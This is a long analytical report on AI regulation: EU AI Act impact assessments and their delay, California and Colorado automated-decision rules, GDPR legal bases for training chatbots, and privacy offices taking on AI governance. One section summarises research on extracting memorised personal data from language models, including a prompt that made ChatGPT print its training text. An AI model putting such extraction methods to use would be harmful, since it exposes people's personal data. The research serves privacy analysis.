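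ECNL welcomed the outcome in May. It had feared that negotiators would in effect replace the FRIA with the DPIA, which organisations do not publish and which in practice does not fully cover fundamental rights. It also noted that its own guide to FRIAs had recommended cross-references. The joint paper that EDRi coordinated in June was more cautious. It accepted cross-references where the DPIA answers the relevant question, but warned that deployers might simply assert that the DPIA covers everything and skip the FRIA. ECNL also signed that paper, so the two texts share an interpretation of the law but differ in emphasis. The IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, written for the privacy profession, describes the change as "greater allowances" for these assessments.

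EDRi bases its warning on how organisations write DPIAs. A DPIA is supposed to cover all of people's rights and freedoms, but according to EDRi most controllers concentrate on data security. This is plausible, because the official guidance that Kasirzadeh and Clifford examined hardly mentioned fairness. If the bank's DPIA deals thoroughly with encryption and briefly with refusals, a FRIA made of cross-references to it will do the same. Much depends on the AI Office's form. If organisations had to state in the form itself which groups the system may harm, they would find it harder to rely on cross-references than if the form had a box for the DPIA's page number.

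Campaigners and bankers both had concerns about another part of the package, the Commission's proposal to stop requiring some providers to register their exemption from the high-risk rules. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can sometimes claim this exemption by declaring that the system poses no significant risk. The German Banking Industry Committee saw some merit in the proposal, but warned that a bank buying such a system would struggle to find out why it was exempt, which the bank would need to know for its own DPIA. The final law keeps the registration requirement but removes two items from the entry, which ECNL identifies as the countries where the system is in use and the reasons for the exemption.

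The amendment's main practical effect is to delay the high-risk rules. The Commission had suggested tying their start to a later decision that the standards were ready. Industry disliked the uncertainty, and AFME, a lobby for banks and other financial firms, asked for a fixed date in December 2027 in its *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the member states rejected the flexible start date, according to Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

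Regulation 2026/1744 sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the duty to carry out a FRIA;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products;
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other older systems can remain exempt permanently. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once someone significantly changes its design. The recitals extend this to later copies of the same model. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 may therefore never have to carry out a FRIA for it, and a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 might not either. ECNL and EDRi expect providers to rush systems onto the market before the deadline. Credit models need regular updating as the economy changes, so banks may lose the exemption sooner than a school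 with a system for marking exams. But nobody yet knows how large an update must be to count as a significant change of design.

As of December 2026, no organisation in the EU has a legal duty to carry out a FRIA. The evidence on whether such forms change anything still comes from DPIAs, Canada's questionnaire and New York's audits.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has regulated automated decisions through its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. In 2020 voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce that law and instructed it to write rules on automated decisions and risk assessments. The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, after nearly two years of argument. Early drafts had covered software that merely helped people decide, as well as some targeted advertising. After businesses and the governor objected to the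 cost and breadth, the board narrowed the rules and removed the references to artificial intelligence.

The final rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, humans in making significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before it uses such technology on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request the system's logic and how it produced the result. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to change the decision.

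These rights closely resemble those in Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR and have the same weakness, which is that human involvement can take a decision outside the rules. California's rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the power to decide differently, because the technology has then not replaced human decision-making. California at least specifies what that person must do, which the text of Article 22 does not, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a clerk simply approve the output.

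The risk assessment closely resembles the DPIA. A business must write one before it uses this technology for a significant decision, sells personal information, or processes sensitive information, among other activities. The assessment describes the purpose, data, benefits, safeguards, and harms to consumers, including discrimination. The business must review it at least every three years. It sends the agency a summary and a senior manager's attestation that the work was done, and the full document only if the agency asks.

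The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. They must assess new risky activities before starting them, and have until the end of 2027 to assess those already under way. The first reports to the agency are due in April 2028. Little of this would affect the bank in the example, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

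### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Its central idea, which came from civil rights law, was that developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. The law resembled the EU's AI Act in separating developers from deployers and in having a category of high-risk systems.

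Privacy law supplied much of the procedure. A deployer had to assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification, and keep the assessments for at least three years. It had to notify people that it was using the system, give reasons for an unfavourable decision, let them correct inaccurate personal data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. If a company followed the law's requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care. The court would have treated paperwork as evidence of fair conduct, as Edelman found American judges had done with employers' anti-discrimination procedures.

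Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law with open misgivings, and technology companies complained about the cost. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original requirements therefore never applied to anyone, and no court had the chance to interpret them.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk management programme and the annual impact assessment. It keeps the requirements for notice, explanation of unfavourable decisions, correction of data and human review. Unlike the 2024 law, it covers only technology that processes personal data. It looks more like a privacy statute than the original did and omits the part that came from civil rights law, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to decisions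 made with software.

The law relies on the individual to act, which Edwards and Veale considered the weakest approach. A woman refused a flat can ask for the reasons and correct an error in her file, but she cannot see whether the software refuses women like her more often, and the law no longer requires the landlord to check. Colorado's general privacy act, in force since July 2023, partly fills the gap by requiring a data protection assessment before a company profiles people in ways that carry a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. The attorney general can ask to see the assessment. The act exempts banks and many other financial institutions, and does not protect job applicants.

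## Consent and other legal grounds for training AI, 2023 to 2026

Data protection law already applies when an AI system is being trained. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from billions of web pages, many of which name people, so a developer subject to the GDPR needs one of its six legal bases, such as consent, to copy and use them. Scholars had doubted for years that online consent protected anybody, and chatbot developers did not ask for it. Between 2023 and 2026, regulators, a German court and the EU's member states came to accept that developers could often rely on another basis, their own legitimate interests.

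### Why consent was already in doubt

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University calculated how long Americans would need to read what they were agreeing to online. The privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites averaged about 2,500 words. At 250 words a minute, one policy takes ten minutes. McDonald and Cranor estimated from traffic data that a typical user visited 1,462 different websites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take:

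1,462 websites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day. Other assumptions gave a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. The traffic data were rough, but even a tenth of the estimate would be about 24 hours of reading.

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that more time would not enable people to manage their own privacy through consent. Privacy law gives people rights to be told how their data is used and to agree or refuse, and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. They do this badly because they rarely read notices, misunderstand them when they do, and discount distant harms. Even a perfectly rational reader would fail, because too many organisations hold data for one person to deal with each of them, and harm often comes from combining facts that seemed trivial when disclosed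 separately. Solove still opposed abolishing consent, because a law that forbade every use people cannot properly assess would also stop them from agreeing to things they want.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum questioned whether consent was the right test. According to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), people share information under the norms of a particular setting. Judging a new use means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. Suppose a mother writes about her son's epilepsy on a public forum for parents in 2014, under her own name, expecting other parents to read it. If a company copies the post nine years later to train a chatbot, the post was never secret, but the recipient and the terms have changed. On Nissenbaum's theory, the company has to justify that change, and a clause in the forum's terms of use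 is not enough. The theory is less helpful on what would be enough, since nobody in 2014 had norms about training chatbots.

Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum described another problem in 2014, one specific to machine learning. If a few of a shop's customers reveal that they are pregnant, the shop can learn how pregnant customers behave and identify the other pregnant customers, who never agreed to disclose anything.

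### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' payment card details. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, emailed 440 affected users in Italy. Ten days after the bug, Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there.

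The order went well beyond the leak. As Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts, the authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not told people about it, produced false statements about them, and let children under 13 use a service meant for older users. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, which came down to these:

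- publish a notice explaining the training, addressed to everyone whose data OpenAI used as well as to its users, and show it before people sign up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interests instead;
- let users and non-users object to the training;
- correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, erase their data;
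- ask users their age at once, and plan a proper age check;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

The Garante did not insist on consent, but its press release on the measures, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), reserved the right to investigate whichever legal basis OpenAI chose. OpenAI chose legitimate interests. It later told the authority that 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI could not practically have asked everyone named in that archive for consent.

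ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with a clearer privacy policy, an age question and a new objection form (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023). According to ThePrint, people using the form had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT was processing their data. The mother from the forum would therefore have had to prompt ChatGPT to produce information about her before she could object. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct data. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a law firm's commentary, noted that the settlement left open whether OpenAI had lawfully collected its existing training data and whether it would delete any of it on request.

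### The fine and the judgment in Rome

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante, had published an inadequate notice, had no age check at launch, and had run its first information campaign without agreeing the content with the authority.

The Garante held that OpenAI had failed to meet its duty of accountability because it could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI dated its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 19 May 2023, and even the first draft, from 24 February, came almost three months after the launch. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training. It sent that question and the one about false statements to the Irish authority.

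Ireland had become involved through the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, after the Garante had opened proceedings but before it imposed the fine.

On 18 March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on jurisdiction alone. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before February 2024. The judge disagreed, holding that a case moves to the lead authority if the company gains an EU establishment at any time before the final decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which authority could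 investigate. The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about its legal basis for training.

*Establish, Then Escape*, a critique of the Rome court's judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, and if Ireland can't, no authority can. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU office, which about a dozen authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those cases by opening an office a month before the first fine. The judge's concern for a clear rule is reasonable, but this rule would reward companies for launching first and opening a European office later.

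No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by the time of the judgment, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators had achieved more through negotiation and urgent court applications. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. That August it went to court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Irish authority also asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to say when such training was lawful.

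### The three-step test

The EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It held that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, if the controller passes a test that European courts had already applied to other kinds of processing:

1. The controller must have a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
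2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so that no less intrusive method would achieve it as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest.

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a customer-service chatbot for online shops on two billion public web pages, including the forum page about the boy's epilepsy.

The company can easily establish a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives a conversational assistant as an example of one. "Advancing artificial intelligence" would probably be too vague, and keeping the pages in case they prove useful would be speculative.

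Necessity is harder to show. Training the chatbot to write as people do requires a great deal of text, but it does not require information about who has epilepsy. The company should therefore consider what it can leave out. It could skip people-search sites and social media profiles, remove phone numbers and email addresses automatically, and test whether licensed or artificial text would work as well. If a trial model trained on one billion filtered pages answers customers as accurately as one trained on two billion, the company will struggle to justify using the second billion. It can't remove all personal data, though, because ordinary writing is full of names.

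The balancing step depends on what the data reveal, how the people concerned may be affected and what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB did not accept that people who publish something online should therefore expect it to be used to train AI. It asked controllers to consider the context, the site's privacy settings and whether the person even knew that the information was public. The mother wrote for other parents, long before chatbots of this kind existed, and has no relationship with the company in Lyon. These facts count against the company, as does the risk that the chatbot could repeat the post and a future employer could learn about her son's illness.

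The company can improve its position with safeguards. The EDPB suggested leaving out sites that contain sensitive material, following the standard files that site owners use to exclude automated programs, allowing some time between collection and training, and letting people object without giving reasons. Skipping health forums would solve the problem here. An objection form would do much less, since the mother doesn't know that the company exists, and the GDPR lets the company publish a general notice if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. If 50 developers each had a form that took ten minutes, she would need more than eight hours to fill them all in, assuming she could find them. Under legitimate interests, people don't have to read 1,462 privacy policies, but they do have to find every developer and object to each one.

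Health data need a separate justification under Article 9 of the GDPR. One justification is that people have "manifestly made public" their own data. That may cover a mother who writes about her own illness, but if she also writes about her son's epilepsy, he has not made that information public himself. The EDPB left Article 9 out of its opinion, so developers who copy the open web in bulk, and who most needed guidance, got none on this point.

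The opinion also covered models that developers had trained unlawfully. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset or even the model. A company that buys the model should make appropriate checks on how it was trained. But if the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

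### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta revised its plans during the pause and announced that it would begin training on the public posts of adult European users on 27 May 2025. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused four days before the start date.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI suited to European users, and that it had no equally effective alternative to training on a large body of real posts. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts and remove direct identifiers such as full names and email addresses. They also gave weight to its having told users how to object or make their posts private. They conceded that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 had no reason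 to expect this use, but did not find that decisive.

The court read Article 9 on sensitive data more leniently than its text might suggest. For posts that mention other people's health or religion, it relied on the Court of Justice's case law on search engines and held that the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. If the mother had posted about her son's epilepsy on Facebook, the prohibition would have applied only after he found out and asked for the information to be removed.

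The ruling falls short of the approval for AI training on public data that many lawyers took it to be. The court examined the case only provisionally, in urgent proceedings that allow no further appeal, and another court could decide differently after a full trial. The case also concerned a company that knew its users and could send them a notice, whereas the company in Lyon knows none of the people on its two billion pages.

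### Erasing a person from a model

The company can quickly delete the forum post from its copy of the web, but that would not change a model it has already trained. In training, a program repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, compares its guess with the real word, and slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The post changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later pages change the same weights again. The model therefore has no separate entry about the boy for an engineer to find and remove. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that this makes the right to object largely theoretical after training.

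The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the post, which can cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate small model on each. With 20 equal parts, erasing one post means retraining on only a twentieth of the data. But a group of small models usually performs worse than one large model on difficult tasks, and if requests affect all 20 parts, every model must be retrained.

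Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but they may hide the material rather than remove it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested methods designed to keep the model otherwise useful and found that the models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, raised the share to 83%.

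A developer can also block a model's output without changing the model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had earlier falsely said had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name protects the person from some harm, but it also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name.

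Correction is harder still, because there may be no false record to change. A language model produces plausible text, and if it has learned little about someone's birthday, it may make up a date. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. The Garante had anticipated the problem in 2023 when it accepted erasure as a substitute for correction, but erasure faces the same technical obstacle.

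Regulators can also take the more drastic step of ordering a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed from customers' pictures without proper permission. But Everalbum was a small company with one product. An order to delete the model behind a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because of a fraction of the pages it was trained on, would be much harder to defend as proportionate.

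### Whether weights contain personal data

All of this assumes that the GDPR applies to the model itself, which is disputed. If a model's weights contain personal data, everyone who runs a copy is processing that data and may have to answer requests for access and erasure. If the weights don't, a person's rights cover the training data and the chatbot's answers, but not the model.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no information about an identifiable person. It reasoned that a model breaks text into fragments of words and stores only mathematical relationships between them, and that the system assembles any name in an answer anew.

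Computer scientists had already shown that language models can reproduce personal data from their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate text and checked 1,800 passages they suspected it had memorized. About 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data, some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print text from its training data instead, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 such passages for about $200. A model that reproduces a phone number exactly must hold the number in some form, even if nobody can identify which weights store it.

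However, a model is much more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data than a single forum post. The EDPB therefore rejected a general answer and asked authorities to examine each model. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about people from it, either by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that someone might reasonably use. The developer has to document this with tests of resistance to known attacks. This approach fits the experiments better than Hamburg's position does, but it gives smaller companies little certainty, since a new attack could turn an anonymous model into personal data.

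Courts have also considered in copyright cases whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them, while the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

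In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation to settle part of the argument, the Digital Omnibus for data. It is separate from the AI Act amendment that became law as Regulation 2026/1744. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029. A new Article 88c would confirm that a controller may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless the person's interests override them or another law requires consent. The controller would have to minimise the data, guard against the model disclosing data it retained, and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to avoid including it and could not remove it without disproportionate effort.

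The member states first rejected Article 88c and then revived it. In February 2026 the European data protection authorities accepted the idea on condition that the law contained safeguards. In April the Council opposed the article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the article back, and on 21 October 2026 the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

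Opposition in the Council had been substantial. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology. Germany delayed the vote over a separate, unsuccessful plan to exempt many companies and associations from the GDPR altogether.

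The Council's version keeps Article 6 as the legal basis and refers to the right to object in Article 21. This right appears weaker than the one the Commission proposed, which would have let people object without giving grounds. Under Article 21, a person has to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result a "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies could use practically all the personal data they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, because the text would presume that an AI company's interest comes first. Its founder, Max Schrems, expects large American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a more cautious version of the same objection, that the clause risks creating a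 presumption in favour of large-scale reuse.

How serious this is depends on which of the three steps the clause settles. If it only confirms that developing AI is a legitimate interest, it changes little, because the company in Lyon had no trouble with that step. If courts take it to mean that the training is also necessary, or that the balance normally favours the developer, noyb is right about the effect. The press reports support the milder reading, since they describe legitimate interests as available only to companies that meet certain standards. But a company's lawyers can still cite a clause written specifically for AI when the balance is close.

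Supporters of reform make an economic case. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argues that authorities already accept legitimate interests for AI, but that without a clear statement in the GDPR, European companies and their investors face a legal risk that foreign competitors avoid. This is only partly true. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and Meta postponed its training for almost a year because of it, but a company that trains a model abroad for customers abroad does avoid the risk. Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the work in the European Parliament, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Other supporters disliked the Council's spring draft, which left many changes to explanatory recitals and EDPB guidance. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained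 that this gave regulators still more influence.

The strongest reply to the economic argument is Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, which also argues from competitiveness. Berjon argues that new and untested legal terms cost small firms more than large ones, which have the lawyers to deal with them, so the AI clauses favour companies that are mostly not European. Berjon cites the Commission's own estimate that its simplification packages combined would save less than €12 billion a year, about 0.07% of the EU's economic output.

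noyb says the Council approved its position with Germany's support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both may be right, since the disagreements that Rudl attributes to Germany concern cookie banners rather than AI, and a government can support one clause and reject the package. Sensitive data are in the Council's text too. White mentions new safeguards under which developers could use them for training.

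The Parliament plans to agree its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Salla shares responsibility with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who has said she will accept no compromises on data protection. In October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Until the new text takes effect, the company in Lyon has to pass all three steps under the existing law.

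### Fast action with a limited reach

The Garante restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch, using the GDPR, which had applied since 2018. The AI Act was still a proposal, and its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI would not have introduced its privacy notice, opt-out and age checks, or decided to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) and establish itself in Europe, without pressure from European regulators. That seems fair for the changes made within weeks of the Italian order. It's less convincing for the Irish subsidiary, since a company with millions of European customers has commercial reasons to open an office there, and the subsidiary saved OpenAI a €15 million fine.

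Regulators also used data protection law against some harms that have little to do with data. One of the Garante's complaints was that ChatGPT might give children unsuitable answers. In February 2023 it had already blocked Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In both cases the authority could act because the company processed users' data without checking their age. An adult who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot has no comparable argument, because the accuracy principle applies only to personal data, which doesn't include a wrong statement about a drug.

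The gap is wider for a model's capabilities. A developer could train a model on licensed software manuals and code, with every programmer's name removed, and pass the three-step test or avoid the GDPR entirely. The model might still be very good at breaking into computer networks. noyb remarks that the heads of AI companies warn of enormous risks from their own products while governments offer them more data. Refusing them the mother's forum post would protect her son's privacy but would not change those risks.

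## Privacy offices take on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employees began pasting customer emails and contracts into it, and companies had to decide who would write the rules for its use. Many chose the privacy office, which already reviewed new software and dealt with regulators. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) found that 55% of the privacy professionals surveyed worked in departments with AI governance duties. By then the IAPP, their professional association, had spent a year arguing that they were the right people to govern AI.

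### Competition for a new task

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control of tasks. When a new technology creates work that nobody controls, neighbouring professions try to take it over. They may persuade legislators to reserve the work for them, persuade the public that they are the experts, or start doing it because a manager asks them to.

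In Abbott's account, abstract knowledge helps a profession expand because its members can apply the same concepts to new problems. One tactic, which Abbott called reduction, is to argue that an apparently new problem is one the profession already treats. Doctors did this when they described heavy drinking, once a matter for clergy and judges, as a disease. Professions often settle for partial control of a task. They may divide it, or one may advise while another decides.

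No profession had claimed AI governance in 2023. Lawyers, security staff, auditors, data scientists and ethics officers could all make a case for taking it on, and the law did not assign it to any of them. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's compulsory data protection officer (DPO). In 2024 the White House created the post of chief AI officer in American federal agencies, even though they already had senior privacy officials. Privacy staff therefore had to win the work inside companies and in public argument.

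### The IAPP's claim to AI governance

The IAPP opened an AI Governance Center in 2023 and held its first AI governance conference in Boston that November. Ruehr and Castic (2023), in *Takeaways From the IAPP's AI Governance Global Conference*, listed the main elements of companies' AI programmes: a committee drawn from several departments, a set of principles and policies, and AI impact assessments. Privacy officers who had prepared companies for the GDPR would have recognised these elements from that work.

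In April 2024, twenty years after its first privacy certificate, the IAPP introduced an exam for a new one, the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Its *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) listed data scientists, project managers and social scientists among the intended candidates, as well as compliance, risk and legal staff. The IAPP could sell training to whichever profession ended up doing AI governance, so its interest was wider than that of its privacy members. Its main annual conference, long called the Global Privacy Summit, has since dropped "Privacy" from its name. Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, wrote in *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit* that the AI sessions no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy event.

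Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at the credit rating agency Fitch Ratings, put the profession's case in an opinion piece for the IAPP: "Most AI governance work is not about algorithms." A privacy officer who reviews a new product asks what data it collects, who can see them, how long the company keeps them and what happens if something goes wrong. A reviewer of an AI system asks why the model exists, what data go into it, how its output affects people and what safeguards there are. Tanriverdi had never written a line of Python and found AI reviews frightening at first, but concluded that privacy staff could do them by asking these questions and making sure somebody accountable answered.

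This is an example of what Abbott called reduction, and it is partly right. Someone who has assessed payroll software without being a programmer can also find out that a recruitment tool has no appeals procedure. Tanriverdi admitted that somebody else would have to check fairness measures and watch for model drift, the loss of accuracy when the world changes after training. But a reviewer also has to judge whether the supplier's answers are good. If a supplier replies that its tool is "98% accurate", a privacy officer needs to know that the error rate could still be much higher for a small group of applicants.

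Other professions have also claimed AI governance. Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola warned in *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative* that organisations without dedicated AI governance risked being left behind. One is AI governance counsel at McDonald's and the other advises Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security and risk specialists, introduced its own certificates in AI auditing and AI security management in 2025.

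In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu described how AI governance work reaches security chiefs. A commercial team wants software to summarise customer feedback, or the legal department wants to review contracts faster, and the request soon raises questions about both privacy and security. Gu is the chief information security officer in China for Haleon, a consumer health company, and also holds IAPP certificates in privacy and AI governance, one example of how some people belong to several of the competing professions.

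### What the surveys measured

The fullest data on who does the work come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the IAPP produced with Credo AI. The report draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. Of their organisations, 77% were working on AI governance, including close to 90% of those already using AI and 30% of those that were not.

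Fifty-seven percent of respondents said the privacy department would become more involved in AI governance, slightly more than named legal and compliance (55%), security (53%) or information technology (52%). Privacy and legal were each named by 22% as the department with primary responsibility, followed by information technology at 17%. Most privacy departments with AI duties therefore probably shared the work or helped someone else with it.

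Journalists and consultants have often made the privacy profession's share sound larger. Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, states that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance, and credits the IAPP's salary report for 2025-26. The figure comes from the *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, and it has a different meaning there. About 81% of respondents had acquired some new responsibility, and 68% of those people had acquired AI governance. The share of all respondents was therefore:

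0.81 × 0.68 = 0.55, or 55%

This matches the IAPP's own figure of 55% for privacy professionals whose departments have AI duties. The salary report uses a later survey, from March and April 2025, with more than 1,600 respondents. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a software company's summary, also traces the 68% to the 2024 report, and gives 36% as the salary survey's own figure for respondents with AI responsibilities. A person can belong to a department with AI duties without having any, and the two surveys reached different people, so the difference between 55% and 36% does not mean that privacy staff were losing the work.

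| Share | What it measures | When the IAPP asked |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Privacy departments that had taken on AI governance | 2023 |
| 68% | People with new duties whose new duties included AI governance | Spring 2024 |
| 55% | All privacy professionals whose departments had AI duties | Spring 2024 |
| 22% | Organisations where privacy had primary responsibility | Spring 2024 |
| 36% | Respondents with AI responsibilities | Spring 2025 |

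A second mistake appeared in *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, a May 2026 interview with Casovan in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger. It reported that 67% of companies gave the privacy department primary responsibility. This is probably a misreading of the IAPP report, where 67% is the share of respondents who were confident of complying with the AI Act if privacy was in charge.

The IAPP itself read rather too much into that confidence. Among all respondents, 52% were somewhat or totally confident of complying with the AI Act, compared with 74% where an ethics and compliance department led the work and 36% where information technology did. The association concluded that privacy and ethics departments were probably the better choice to lead. But the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, months after the survey, so no organisation's compliance had yet been tested,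 and many respondents were rating their own department.

The sample favours the profession in other ways. Casovan told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but the bias seems larger than that. At least 77% of salary survey respondents held an IAPP certificate, according to the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025). A company where engineers manage AI risk and no one belongs to the IAPP would hardly appear in its data. Nearly two thirds of respondents to the 2024 survey worked for organisations headquartered in North America. The surveys are better evidence of what privacy staff do than of how organisations in general govern AI.

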